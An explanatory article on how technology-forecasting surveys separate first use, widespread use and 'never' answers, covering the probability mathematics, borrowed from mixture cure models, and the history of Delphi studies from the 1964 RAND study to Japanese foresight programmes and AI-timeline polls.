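# How expert surveys ask about a technology's first use, widespread use and non-adoption

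## What the three dates mean and why surveys ask for them

Governments, companies and researchers often ask experts when a new technology will arrive. The answer is usually a year, which depends a good deal on what the respondent counts as arrival. Careful survey designers therefore ask separately about a technology's first use, its widespread use and the chance that nobody ever uses it, and some attach a probability to each date. These surveys are part of technology forecasting, which the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines as predicting, among other things, a technology's invention, timing and rate of diffusion.

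### A vague question and three precise ones

Suppose a survey asks, "When will robots do household work?" One respondent answers 2027, thinking of a prototype that folds shirts in a laboratory. Another answers 2031, when they expect the first family to buy such a machine. A third answers 2055, when they expect half of all homes to have one. These three may agree on every point about robots and still appear to disagree by decades. A fourth respondent doubts that families will ever want a household robot but has nowhere to say so. A fifth says the event has already happened, because robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for years.

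Survey designers met this difficulty early. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, first asked a panel of automation experts about "robot services" for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection. In that round, they told respondents to date any gradual development from the time when its effect on society would no longer be negligible. This gave the question another possible meaning, different from both the first sale and a robot in half of all homes. In a later round, they changed the item to "widespread use" of such services.

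A precise version has to begin with the machine. Let it be a robot that washes dishes, does laundry and tidies rooms in an ordinary home, with no person steering it. The questions can then run as follows:

1. By what year is there a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that at least one household somewhere will have paid for such a robot and used it every week for three months?
2. By what year is there a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that half of the households in Japan will use one every week?
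3. What is the chance that the first of these events never happens, at any time? What is the chance that the second never happens?

The last item needs both parts because someone may be sure that a few rich households will buy the robot and equally sure that most households never will.

### The terms

First use happens when anyone, anywhere, first puts a technology to real use, as the survey defines it. Here a household has to pay for the robot and keep using it, so a laboratory demonstration does not count. Widespread use happens when use passes a stated threshold, here half of Japanese households. *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) used similar stages to compare two national surveys. "Development" meant the completion of a first prototype. "Practical use" meant the first object that people could put to practical use, once it had proved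 economically acceptable, and "widespread use" meant that it had then become common.

"Never" means that the event will not happen at any time, which is a stronger claim than "not by 2060". The difference matters because every questionnaire has a survey horizon, the last year it covers. The Japanese survey that Kuwahara and colleagues compared with its German counterpart looked thirty years ahead, to 2020. Gordon and Helmer reported a majority opinion that control of gravity would probably never come, and at any rate not within fifty years, which combines the two claims. A respondent could agree that it would not come within fifty years but think it would probably come later.

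Feasibility means that people could build or use the technology, whether or not anyone chooses to. Adoption means that people or organisations use it. A robot that cleans a whole house but costs as much as the house is feasible, but hardly any household would adopt it. Gordon and Helmer made this distinction in one of their items, where they asked about the "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)" of correcting hereditary defects by modifying genes.

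Surveyors can ask about probability in two ways. In a fixed-probability question, they give the probability and ask for the year, as in the robot questions above. In a fixed-year question, they give the year and ask for the probability, for example how likely it is that half of Japanese households will use the robot by 2050. Gordon and Helmer used both forms, asking one panel for the years by which the chance of various inventions would reach 50% and 90%, and another how likely a major war was within ten years and within twenty-five.

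The 10% year in such an answer is the year by which the respondent thinks the event has a 10% chance of having happened. Readers can easily mistake it for the date of first use, which is a separate event. A respondent might give widespread use of household robots a 10% chance by 2040 and still be nearly certain that the first household will have one by 2032.

Surveys usually summarize a group's answers with the median and the quartile range. The median is the year with half of the answers before it and half after, and the quartile range spans the middle half of the answers. The 50% years that Gordon and Helmer collected in 1963 for reliable weather forecasts had a median of 1975 and a quartile range from 1972 to 1988. This range measures how much the experts differed from one another, but does not directly measure how unsure each of them was. Measuring that requires each expert to give years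 for at least two probability levels.

Many of these surveys are Delphi surveys. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, define the method by four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary as the group's judgement. Between rounds, experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own, so the dates can change. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that repetition in a Japanese survey had moved the expected date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics.

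### Reasons for asking separately

The reason designers state most plainly is that respondents should all answer the same question. Rowe and Wright recommend definitions for this purpose, and illustrate the danger of leaving terms undefined with a 1940 American survey. In it, 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but 22% said they believed in it to the extent of letting radicals hold meetings. "Household work" and "arrive" can also be read in different ways. Gordon and Helmer said one of their own mistakes was asking for a specific date for events that were "inherently a matter of gradual development". Some of their panels had in effect split the date themselves. On implanted artificial organs, the majority thought that heart valves and pacemakers were already in use and that whole organs would come later.

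A second purpose is comparison. Kuwahara and colleagues sorted 1,146 topics by stage so that analysts could compare fields of technology and compare the stages with one another. Four of the 98 topics in life science concerned widespread use, compared with 31 of the 72 in production. A difference between the two fields' average dates would therefore partly reflect which stages the question-writers had chosen, not just how fast each field was expected to progress.

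Separate questions can also show whether experts disagree about the technology or about its uptake, though this is more an inference from results than a stated aim. Gordon and Helmer's population panel agreed much more closely on when birth control would be available than on how far people would accept it. If the survey had asked only when birth control would "arrive", readers could not have known that most of the doubt was about human behaviour.

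Their weapons panel shows the same thing. For each weapon, it gave one date assuming governments carried on as before, a second assuming a crash programme, and a third with no assumption. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. The dates with no assumption were about 30% less precise (measured as the inverse of the quartile range) than those assuming governments carried on as before. Gordon and Helmer attributed the loss to doubt about whether a crash programme would happen. A question about household robots that leaves subsidies, prices and safety rules unspecified will likewise mix judgements about engineering and politics.

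Surveys could also put the separate questions to different people, though this too is an inference. Kuwahara and colleagues warn that specialists working on a development tend to be optimistic about it, and advise surveyors to include well-informed people from outside. A roboticist may know a lot about grippers but very little about what families will spend. Separate questions let an analyst see which part of the forecast rests on which kind of knowledge.

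The case from decisions is also inferred, but from a principle that the National Research Council does state, that a forecast is valuable if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. Different decisions depend on different events. A safety regulator has to have rules ready for the first household that buys the robot, and should look at the 10% year for first use because being late is harmful. A college planning to retrain domestic cleaners can wait for signs of widespread use. An investor in the robot's maker needs the probability that the product never finds a market, which a date doesn't give. People do use such forecasts in planning. When the Japanese survey's organisers questioned buyers of an earlier report, about 70% had bought it for research and development or for business plans, and 76% had used the forecast dates.

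A "never" option gives sceptics a way to record their view. Without one, they have to invent a date, write down the last year on the form or leave a blank, and an analyst cannot tell whether a blank means "never" or "no idea". This reason, too, is inferred from how the answers work. Gordon and Helmer let respondents answer "never", and the answers show that respondents used it for more than technical failure. Most thought that a universal language growing out of automated communication was possible within a few decades, but expected that it would never actually develop because people would have less need of it. A question about feasibility alone would have missed this expectation of non-adoption. There is also some evidence that forecasting when an event will occur and forecasting whether it will are different tasks for a group of experts. Rowe and Wright cite a 1984 experiment by Parenté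 and colleagues in which Delphi rounds improved forecasts of when an event would occur but not forecasts of whether it would. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason not to treat a more precise date as evidence that the event is more likely.

Asking for dates at different probability levels shows how sure a respondent is. Two people may both give 2040 as their 50% year but give 2045 and 2090 as their 90% years, and a planner should treat their answers quite differently. In Gordon and Helmer's data, the wait until the 90% year was typically 1.8 times the wait until the 50% year, so a 50% chance within ten years went with a 90% chance within eighteen. Kuwahara and colleagues describe a looser method in which respondents gave a date and then separately rated their certainty. A low rating is ambiguous under this method, because the respondent may doubt the year or doubt that the event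 will happen at all.

### What the format costs

The first drawback is the extra work for respondents. The three robot questions require eight numbers, where the vague one required a single year. The largest fields in the Japanese survey had 108 topics each, so eight numbers per topic would come to 864 answers, in addition to the existing questions about importance, constraints and international cooperation. This burden is a likely reason that Kuwahara and colleagues gave each topic a single stage, though they don't say so. Fatigue can also distort the answers of respondents who don't drop out. Kuwahara and colleagues report from earlier literature on third and fourth Delphi rounds that some participants changed their answers against their own conviction just to end the questioning. The resulting agreement isn't evidence of a shared view, but it looks the same as real agreement in the survey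 data.

The second difficulty is defining a threshold. "Half of households" doesn't specify which country, whether renting counts as using, or whether a robot that only does the dishes qualifies. Kuwahara and colleagues define widespread use as "widely and commonly used", which contains no number, so one expert could have had a tenth of homes in mind and another nine tenths. Loose wording also makes it harder to judge later whether a forecast came true. When NISTEP, the Japanese government institute for science and technology policy, had panels judge the forecasts in Japan's earlier surveys, the panels used a middle category, "partially realized", between the successes and the failures.

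Gordon and Helmer thought that precise questions often required legalistic phrasing that would repel many respondents, and Rowe and Wright want a question long enough to define the event but not so long that it overloads the reader. More precise wording may also change the event being forecast. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the latest quarter of answers began at "never". When they asked instead about a machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests, the latest quarter began at 2025, and after a further clarification it began at 2000. The experts now agreed much more closely, but about a much smaller claim. Testing the questionnaire on a few people first helps to catch such problems. The organisers of the Delphi survey in the National Research Council's *Visionary Manufacturing Challenges for 2020* (1998) tried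 their first questionnaire on seven people and revised it before sending it out.

Asking for more answers also gives respondents more chances to contradict themselves. They may put widespread use before first use, or give widespread use a 50% chance of happening by 2050 and a 60% chance of never happening. Rowe and Wright advise surveyors to ask for both the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it will not, and to check that the two add up to one. They report that most untrained people give probabilities that add up to one when there are two outcomes, but that more people exceed one as the number of outcomes grows. The order of the questions also matters, because respondents who name the 50% year first tend to keep the other years too close to it. When answers contradict each other, Rowe and Wright recommend showing forecasters the contradiction and letting them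 resolve it, which in a survey of more than two thousand experts means another round of questionnaires.

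## What the three answers say in terms of probability

A single curve, F(t), can represent everything a respondent believes about when one event will happen, such as the first household use of a cleaning robot. F(t) is the probability that the event will have happened by t years from now. The curve never falls, because an event that has happened within ten years has also happened within twenty. The answer to a fixed-year question is the height of the curve in that year, and the answer to a fixed-probability question is the year in which the curve reaches the given probability. Widespread use is a separate event and has its own curve.

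### A curve that stops short of certainty

If a respondent thinks the event may never happen, the curve levels off below 100%. Let p be the never probability, and let G(t) be the probability that the event has happened by year t on the assumption that it happens at some time. Then

F(t) = (1 − p) × G(t)

F is the probability that the technology is adopted by a given year, and G is the same probability assuming that it is adopted eventually. G rises towards 100% over time, but F cannot rise above 1 − p, where p is the probability that the technology is never adopted. A conditional date is a year read from G, and an unconditional date is read from F.

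Suppose that p is 20% and that G is an exponential curve with a median of 15 years. The remaining probability then halves every 15 years, so G is 50% after 15 years, 75% after 30 and 87.5% after 45. The unconditional median is the year in which 0.8 × G(t) reaches 50%. This requires G to reach 62.5%, which takes about 21 years. The unconditional 75% date requires G to reach 93.75%, which takes 60 years. There is no unconditional 90% date, because G would have to reach 112.5%.

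| Probability level | Conditional date (from G) | Unconditional date (from F) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 25% | 6.2 years | 8.1 years |
| 50% | 15 years | 21 years |
| 75% | 30 years | 60 years |
| 90% | 50 years | none |

The chance of "never" hardly changes the early dates, but it doubles the wait for the 75% date and means there is no 90% date. A respondent with these beliefs who leaves the 90% box empty has therefore answered correctly. If p rises to 40% and G stays the same, the unconditional median moves from 21 years to 39, and once p reaches 50% there is no median date. Any chance of an infinite wait makes the average wait infinite, so such a respondent can only give an average date that is conditional on the event happening.

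The wording of a question should make clear which curve it concerns. The answer to "By what year is there a 50% chance that this will have happened?" is a year from F, and the answer to "If this happens, when will it happen?" is a year from G. Respondents may not notice the difference, so if someone answers "in 15 years", the analyst cannot tell from that number alone whether they allowed for the possibility that it never happens.

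### The same formula in medicine

Medical statisticians call this formula a mixture cure model and use it for patients who may never relapse or die of their disease. They call the share of patients who never have the event the cure fraction. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace the model to Boag, who in 1949 fitted it to data on 121 women with breast cancer. He assumed that treatment had permanently cured some of them and that the survival times of the rest followed a lognormal distribution. For Boag's patients, Maller and colleagues estimate a cure fraction of 30% (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%).

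*Cure models in survival analysis* (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017) describes the model as treating the waiting time of a "cured" subject as infinite. The model is also used outside medicine. Economists apply it to unemployed people, some of whom never find another job, and engineers apply it to devices that never fail. Marketing researchers use it for the time until someone buys a new product, which is close to what a technology survey calls adoption. The notation varies. Maller and colleagues use p for the share that can have the event, which is 1 − p in the formula above, while *Approximate Bayesian inference for mixture cure models* (2018) uses η for the never share.

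In a hospital, the cure fraction is a share of a population, and doctors can follow hundreds of patients and watch the curve flatten. The first household use of a robot happens once or not at all, so p can only be a degree of belief. The mathematics is the same, because *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) defines the cure fraction as the probability that a single random waiting time is infinite, and this definition also fits a belief about one event. But nobody can estimate that belief by counting cases, so researchers have to ask experts for it in a survey.

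The medical literature gives good reason to doubt that an analyst could work out p from the dates instead. In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain that when a study ends too early, patients who would have relapsed later look exactly like patients who are cured. In their example, a leukaemia trial, the survival curve is still falling when they cut the data off at one year. With the full follow-up of about seven years, the curve is flat for more than a year at the end. They also cite Othus and colleagues, who fitted cure models to six cancer trials at an earlier and a later follow-up and found that the early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

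A survey horizon cuts the curve off in the same way. Someone with the beliefs in the worked example would put the chance of the event at 30% within ten years, 48% within twenty and 60% within thirty. A second respondent may be certain that the event will happen some day but allow for very long delays. If that belief follows a log-logistic curve with a median of 21 years, which has a much longer tail than the exponential, it can produce the same three percentages after rounding. The second respondent's probability reaches about 93% after 200 years, while the first's never exceeds 80%, but no analysis of their answers about the first thirty years can distinguish the two beliefs.

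In the same body of work, Maller and colleagues give the probability that a patient is cured after t years without the event, which is p / (1 − F(t)) in the notation above. In the worked example, the chance of "never" starts at 20% and rises to 33% after 15 years without the event, 50% after 30 years and 80% after 60. An expert who answers the same survey again a generation later may therefore report a much higher probability of "never", even if all they have learned is that the event hasn't happened yet.

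### Two readings of "earliest date"

People who ask for the "earliest date" of a technology may want an early quantile, such as the 10% year for widespread use, or the date of first use, which has its own 10%, 50% and 90% years.

Real questionnaires have used the word "earliest" without making clear which meaning they intend. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that asked for the "earliest" time at which machines could reproduce human learning and the rest of human intelligence. One participant could have chosen the soonest period that seemed at all possible, and another the period in which they really expected the first such machine. Daye (2018) describes the surveys run by NISTEP, the Japanese institute, as asking when an innovation will be made and when Japanese society will implement it. Those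 two dates refer to different events, so they are not early and late estimates of the same one.

Experiments on everyday language suggest that words like "can" and "possibly" don't express a clear probability either. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) told people the range of a product's performance and asked them to complete sentences about it. For laptop batteries that ran between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5, the extreme of the range. Yet in another experiment, people took statements with "can" to describe something probable. If the same holds for dates, an expert who says that household robots "could arrive as early as 2030" may mean that 2030 is a remote possibility, while a journalist may report it as a likely date.

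Phrasing also affects which extreme people estimate. In *How Fast Can You (possibly) Do It*, Løhre and Teigen (2014) found that statements about what a person can possibly do led to short time estimates, while statements about how long a task possibly takes led to long ones. The same expert may therefore answer "How soon could engineers possibly build this?" from the early end of their probability curve and "How long could this possibly take?" from the late end. Official scales of probability words are little help here. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, notes that the reports of the UN's climate panel often use "can" and "could", although the panel's scale gives these words no defined probability.

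The error is greatest when a report treats an "earliest" date as the start of a process and then calculates how long the process takes. In *Global Diffusion of Technological Innovations*, Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary studied digital telephone switches in more than 160 countries and found that Gabon, Gambia and Jamaica went fully digital within their first year of use. An expert making a forecast for such a country before the change began might give a 10% date 2 years away and a 50% date 15 years away, while being sure that the change would take less than a year once it started. An analyst who labels the 10% date "first use" and the 50% date "widespread use" will report a 13-year rollout, but the 13-year gap reflects only the expert's uncertainty about when the change will begin.

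The mistake can also shorten the gap between first use and widespread use. Suppose an expert is confident that a few rich households will have robots in three years, and sees a 10% chance that half of all homes will have one within ten years and a 50% chance within thirty. The mislabelled report gives a gap of 20 years, from year ten to year thirty, while the expert expects a gap of about 27 years, from year three to year thirty.

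### How the answers for first and widespread use limit each other

A technology cannot be in widespread use before anyone has used it, so a respondent's probability for widespread use by any given year cannot be higher than their probability for first use by that year. At any given probability level, the date for widespread use must be the same as the date for first use or later. If first use has no date at that level, widespread use cannot have one either.

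The probability that a technology never reaches widespread use must be at least as high as the probability that it is never used at all. If p₁ is the probability that first use never happens, and q is the probability that the technology never becomes common even though someone has used it, then the probability that it never reaches widespread use is p₁ + (1 − p₁) × q. For example, a respondent who gives household robots a 10% chance of never reaching a first household, and a 30% chance of never catching on after that, should put the chance of "never" for widespread use at 37%.

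Dekimpe and colleagues built this order into their model of telephone switches. Each country has no digital switches, some, or only digital switches. It can move from none to some and from some to all, or straight from none to all. The model has no state in which a country has finished adopting without having started. A questionnaire doesn't enforce this order, and Teigen notes that people's intuitive probabilities may break basic rules, including the rule that two things together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

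An analyst needs to check the survey's definitions before calling a pair of answers contradictory. The rules hold only if those definitions make widespread use impossible without first use. For example, a survey might count first use only once a household has paid for the robot. If a government gave robots away, half of all homes could have one before any household had paid, and a respondent who foresaw this would be right to date widespread use before first use.

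Answers at different probability levels can also be consistent even when they seem contradictory. For example, a respondent may reasonably give a 10% date for widespread use that is earlier than their 50% date for first use.

Conditional dates are harder still, because the two events have different conditions. Suppose a respondent sees a 40% chance that a good robot goes on sale in year 5 and becomes common by year 15, and a 60% chance that the first robot comes only in year 40, when housing has changed so much that it never catches on. The median date for first use is year 40, but widespread use, if it happens at all, happens by year 15. A table of conditional dates would therefore put widespread use 25 years before first use, even though the respondent's beliefs are coherent. The unconditional answers avoid this reversal, because widespread use has a 60% chance of never happening and so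 has no 50% date. Researchers who want to check respondents' consistency should therefore ask for unconditional dates, or for the probabilities of "never" needed to calculate them.

### Why the median waits do not add up

The median time to widespread use is not generally the sum of the median time to first use and the median lag from first to widespread use. Suppose those two medians are 10 and 15 years, and that the time to first use and the lag are independent and exponentially distributed, with no chance of "never" for either. The medians add up to 25 years, but the median time to widespread use is 30.

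In this case, the probability that widespread use has not happened after t years is 3x² − 2x³, where x is 2 to the power −t/30. After 30 years, x is one half, and so is the probability. After 25 years, the chance that widespread use has happened is only 41%.

| Probability level | First use | Lag | Sum of the two | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 3.8 years | 9.4 years |
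| 50% | 10 years | 15 years | 25 years | 30 years |
| 90% | 33 years | 50 years | 83 years | 71 years |

Adding the medians of the two stages underestimates the median wait for widespread use because the waits are lopsided. A lag can be at most 15 years shorter than its median, but it can be 50 or more years longer. Adding the 10% figures gives a proportionally much larger underestimate, since widespread use would arrive within four years only if both stages went unusually fast. Adding the 90% figures overestimates the wait, because the two stages are rarely both very slow. Averages can be added, so the average waits here of about 14 and 22 years give an average wait of 36 years for widespread use.

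Subtracting medians fails for the same reason. From medians of 10 years for first use and 30 years for widespread use, a reader would conclude that the respondent expects the technology to take 20 years to spread, but the respondent's median for the lag is 15. This example also contains the harmless oddity mentioned earlier, because the 10% date for widespread use (9.4 years) comes just before the median for first use.

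The error in simply adding the two medians depends on how the two waits are linked. If a later start always meant a slower spread, the median time to widespread use would equal their sum, 25 years. Dekimpe and colleagues suggest a reason for the opposite link: countries that try a technology later may complete the change faster by learning from earlier adopters. If the latest starters were always the fastest to finish, the median would again be just under 30 years. Surveys rarely ask how the two waits are related, and without that information readers cannot work out a date for widespread use from the two medians.

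Asking directly for the date of widespread use is safer, and a separate question can cover the lag if it matters. Müller and Bostrom asked about a lag separately in a survey of artificial intelligence researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013. They told respondents to assume that a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of that machine, another would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% and 75%. These answers describe the lag itself, so nobody has to estimate it by subtracting one date from another.

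### Answers that are not dates

A respondent who gives no year may mean one of at least four things. "Never" assigns a high probability to the event not happening at all. "After the survey horizon" means only that the event will probably not happen before the last year on the form. "I don't know" means that the respondent has no probability curve to give, or won't commit to one. "It should not happen" is a judgement about whether the event would be good.

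Merging the first two can make a large difference. In the worked example with a 20% never probability, the chance that the event has not happened within a thirty-year horizon is 40%, and only half of that is "never". The horizon also creates another kind of conditional date. If the respondent assumes that the event will happen within thirty years, the median is about 10 years. If they assume only that it will happen at some time, the median is 15 years, and with no assumption it is 21. The same beliefs therefore give three medians, and a median reported without its condition could be any of them.

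The 2006 Dartmouth poll offered "never" as a separate answer from "more than 50 years". When asked about machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". If the poll had combined these into "not within 50 years", the result would have been 81%, and readers could not have known that half of these people expected the machines to come eventually. Another question in the poll was less carefully worded, because its last dated answer, "within the next 100 years or more", covers every possible date. Müller and Bostrom reproduce an older poll, published in 1973 by Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. The shares for its five answers, which range from 5 years to more than 50, add up to 62%. The figures don't show whether the remaining respondents thought "never", had no opinion or skipped the question.

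Turning "don't know" into a number would be a mistake, because a respondent who has no idea whether household robots will catch on has not put the chance at 50%, let alone answered "never". Counting these respondents as sceptics raises the apparent probability of "never", and an analyst who drops them should at least report how many there were.

"It should not happen" is not a forecast, since someone can object to robots caring for children and still think it nearly certain that parents will buy them. The two are easy to confuse because people who oppose a technology may also expect it to fail. Opposition affects a respondent's forecast only if they expect it to have an effect, for example through a ban. Even then, it raises the probability that the technology will never be adopted but does not change the probability that it will never be feasible. Respondents are less likely to use the "never"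 box to object if a separate question asks whether the technology is desirable.

### A tick or a percentage

Surveys that allow "never" can offer a box to tick or ask for a percentage. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to choose a year up to 5000 or tick "never" for each of three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%. Two respondents (1.2%) ticked "never" at 10%, seven (4.1%) at 50% and 28 (16.5%) at 90%. Taken at face value, a tick at 90% means that the respondent's curve never reaches 90%, so p, the probability of "never", is at least 10%. A tick at 50% means that p is at least 50%, and a tick at 10% means that it is at least 90%.

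If respondents were consistent, 21 of the 28 had a never probability between 10% and 50%, five had one between 50% and 90%, and two had one of 90% or more. These bands are broad. A respondent with a never probability of 12% would tick the same boxes as one with 45%, and anyone below 10% would give the same answers as someone certain that the machine will come. The probabilities are also conditional, because Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. A respondent who expected a catastrophe to end all research therefore had no reason to tick "never" on that account.

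Answers are much harder to interpret when a survey offers a single "never" box beside a single date, because respondents aren't told how sure they need to be to tick the box. Someone who thinks "never" is 60% likely might tick it because it is the most likely outcome, or might give the year they would expect the event if they were wrong about "never". A tick can therefore mean anything from mild doubt to complete certainty.

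The wording of a "never" option may also affect how many respondents choose it. In the same survey, 17.8% of respondents agreed that "no method will ever contribute" to building such a machine, but only 4.1% ticked "never" for the 50% date. Some may have skipped the date question, and others may have agreed with the statement about methods to express general scepticism.

Asking directly "What is the chance that this never happens?" gives p as a number, without the bands. It adds a question to the form and assumes people can put a meaningful figure on a remote possibility, which Teigen's review gives some reason to doubt. But the figure lets an analyst check the dates. A respondent who gives a 20% chance of never and still fills in a year for 90% has either made a slip or given a conditional date. If the date is conditional, the analyst can keep the year and relabel it as the respondent's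 unconditional 72% date, because 80% of 90% is 72%.

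## Technology surveys from the 1964 RAND study to national foresight programmes

The Delphi method began at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the late 1940s. According to Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critical review that RAND published, the early studies dealt mainly with scientific and technological forecasts, and RAND thought of them as experiments. Gordon and Helmer ran their study in 1963 and 1964. They reprinted their questionnaires, so readers can follow how the forecast dates shifted as the questions changed.

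### Six panels and four rounds

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. RAND employed 35 of them and used another seven as consultants. Respondents from outside its staff included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the philosopher Carl Hempel. The 82 included 51 engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians, and 21 economists and other social scientists.

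The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned an average of 14.5 copies per round. Everyone saw the questionnaires for all six panels and joined any other panel whose questionnaire they filled in, so membership changed a good deal. In the science panel, 11 people answered the second questionnaire, 18 the third and 23 the fourth. Nearly half of that panel's participants answered only once, and fewer than one in ten answered all four times.

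In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to name inventions and discoveries that the world urgently needed and that were feasible within fifty years. This wording left out anything that a respondent thought impossible or that nobody would want. The list therefore contained few items that the panel was likely to answer with "never" when it later estimated dates.

In the second round, panel members received a list of 49 suggested inventions. For each invention, they divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods, according to how likely they thought it was to come into use in each. The periods included 1997 to 2013 and "later than 2013". Gordon and Helmer then worked out roughly when each person's running total reached 50%. For example, someone who gave 40 points to the years before 1997 and 30 points to the period from 1997 to 2013 would reach 50% about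 a third of the way through that period, in 2002.

This method recorded much of each respondent's probability curve, but the published results kept only one point on it. The last period was also open-ended. If a respondent had assigned only 45 points to the years up to 2013, their 50% year fell somewhere in that last period, and the analysts had to supply a year the respondent had not given.

By the third round, Gordon and Helmer thought the panel broadly agreed on ten of the 49 items, such as that reliable weather forecasts would come "not within 5 but within 35 years". They told the panel this and invited objections. For 17 of the remaining items, they now asked directly for the years by which the probability would reach 50% and 90%. Respondents whose 50% year was unusually early or late also had to give a reason.

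The prompts for these reasons did not always include "never". The prompt on personality drugs was "Why before 1987 or after 2013 (or never)?" The one on the genetic control of heredity left out "or never", because the panel's earlier answers seemed to show that everyone expected it to happen eventually. Yet the fourth questionnaire reported that a minority thought it would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to treat an embryo they could not reach. Some of the panel evidently doubted that it would ever happen, and the wording of the third questionnaire had given them less encouragement to say so.

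### Two questions that changed between rounds

Gordon and Helmer reworded some items because they suspected that experts disagreed more about what the question meant than about the facts. They illustrated the procedure with the items on heredity and on personality drugs.

| Item and round | What the panel had to date | Median 50% year | Quartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity, round 2 | Chemical control over heredity | 1993 | 1982–2033 |
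| Heredity, round 3 | Feasibility of chemical control over hereditary defects | 2000 | 1989–2015 |
| Heredity, round 4 | Feasibility, but not necessarily acceptance, of correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 |
| Drugs, round 2 | Popular use of personality control drugs | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| Drugs, round 3 | Widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs for personality control | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
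| Drugs, round 4 | The same for non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, that produce specific changes in personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The heredity item changed from a question about actual use to one about feasibility, and its scope narrowed from heredity in general to some hereditary defects. Both changes should have made the date earlier or left it unchanged, since a treatment has to be feasible before anyone can use it, but the median moved seven years later. The new wording alone cannot explain this if the same people answered with the same beliefs. The quartile range shrank from 51 years to 20, which fits the idea that respondents had read the original question in different ways.

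The median for personality drugs moved much further, from 2050 to 1983 in two rounds, even though the later versions of the question explicitly required social acceptance. There are several possible reasons. The new wording may have brought milder drugs to mind, since "changes in personality" sounds less sinister than "control". The panel had also seen a summary of its earlier answers, and before the last round Gordon and Helmer told it that the majority expected the drugs by 2000. A minority expected a wait of fifty years or more, because research had barely begun and the public would react badly.

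The other two reasons don't involve anyone changing their mind. Only 11 people answered the second science questionnaire, so at least 12 of the 23 who answered the final one had not answered the second. The 2050 median came from the form that grouped every date after 2013 into a single open-ended period. The median and the upper quartile were both 2050, which suggests that the analysts may have used that year for several respondents who had answered only "later than 2013".

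Gordon and Helmer only conjectured that the sharper wording had narrowed the range of answers, and they were even less certain why the medians had shifted. To separate the causes, they would have had to give the old and new wordings to different people at the same time.

The 1964 RAND study was less cautious when it combined the panels' answers into a picture of the world in 1984, stating that the use of personality-control drugs "will be widespread and widely accepted". It based this on a 50% year of 1983, meaning that a typical panel member thought the drugs were about as likely as not to be in widespread use by then. A quarter of the panel did not expect even odds until 2000 or later.

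### Dating a gradual change

The science panel's form also included the instruction to date gradual developments from when their effect on society stopped being negligible, with synthetic food as an example. Respondents still had to decide what counted as negligible. An economist might consider the effect of synthetic protein negligible until it changed the price of meat, while a nutritionist might count the first school canteen that served it.

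Several of Gordon and Helmer's final items had much clearer thresholds. One was about farming the oceans to produce at least 20% of the world's food. Another was about when automation of office work and services would displace 25% of the current workforce. Respondents could still disagree about how to measure these shares, but they could not have entirely different stages of the process in mind.

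The space panel came closest to separating first use from routine use. It had separate items for a manned landing on the Moon, a temporary base with two men for a month, a permanent base with ten men, and regular commercial traffic to a lunar colony. These appear in the results in this order, with many other items in between. Because the items were separate, nobody had to decide whether the "arrival" of lunar travel meant the first landing or the first scheduled flight.

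For most technologies, the 1964 RAND study's panels dated only one stage, and the stage varied from item to item. The science panel's final chart, which Gordon and Helmer arranged by median date, includes the creation of a primitive form of artificial life, the feasibility of limited weather control, the economic feasibility of making synthetic protein and the widespread use of personality drugs. The order does not show which technology the panel expected to develop fastest, because some dates mark a laboratory success and others mark widespread use.

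### Dates that assumed a decision

The weapons panel suggested 58 developments, but Gordon and Helmer included only 32 in their published chart. They dropped the others because most of the panel thought them too unlikely to become feasible in the foreseeable future, too ineffective even if built, or both. This was a reasonable way to shorten a questionnaire, but it removed many of the items on which the panel was most pessimistic. A reader who sees only the chart will therefore underestimate how often these experts expected a proposed weapon to prove infeasible or ineffective.

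In the last round, the panel gave dates without assuming either a crash programme or business as usual. Gordon and Helmer called these dates "absolute". If doubt about a crash programme were the only uncertainty, an absolute date should fall between the panel's earlier dates for a crash programme and for business as usual. For example, an expert who expects a weapon in 5 years with a crash programme and in 12 years without one would have no reason to expect it in 15 years, however unsure they are about the programme.

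Yet in a few cases the median absolute date was later than both. Gordon and Helmer thought the experts might have changed their minds between rounds, but considered it more probable that respondents in the earlier round had silently assumed a government had already decided to go ahead with the weapon. Their "business as usual" date would then have been conditional on that decision, an estimate of how long the work would take once it had begun. In the last round, they had to allow for the chance that nobody would order the weapon soon, or at all.

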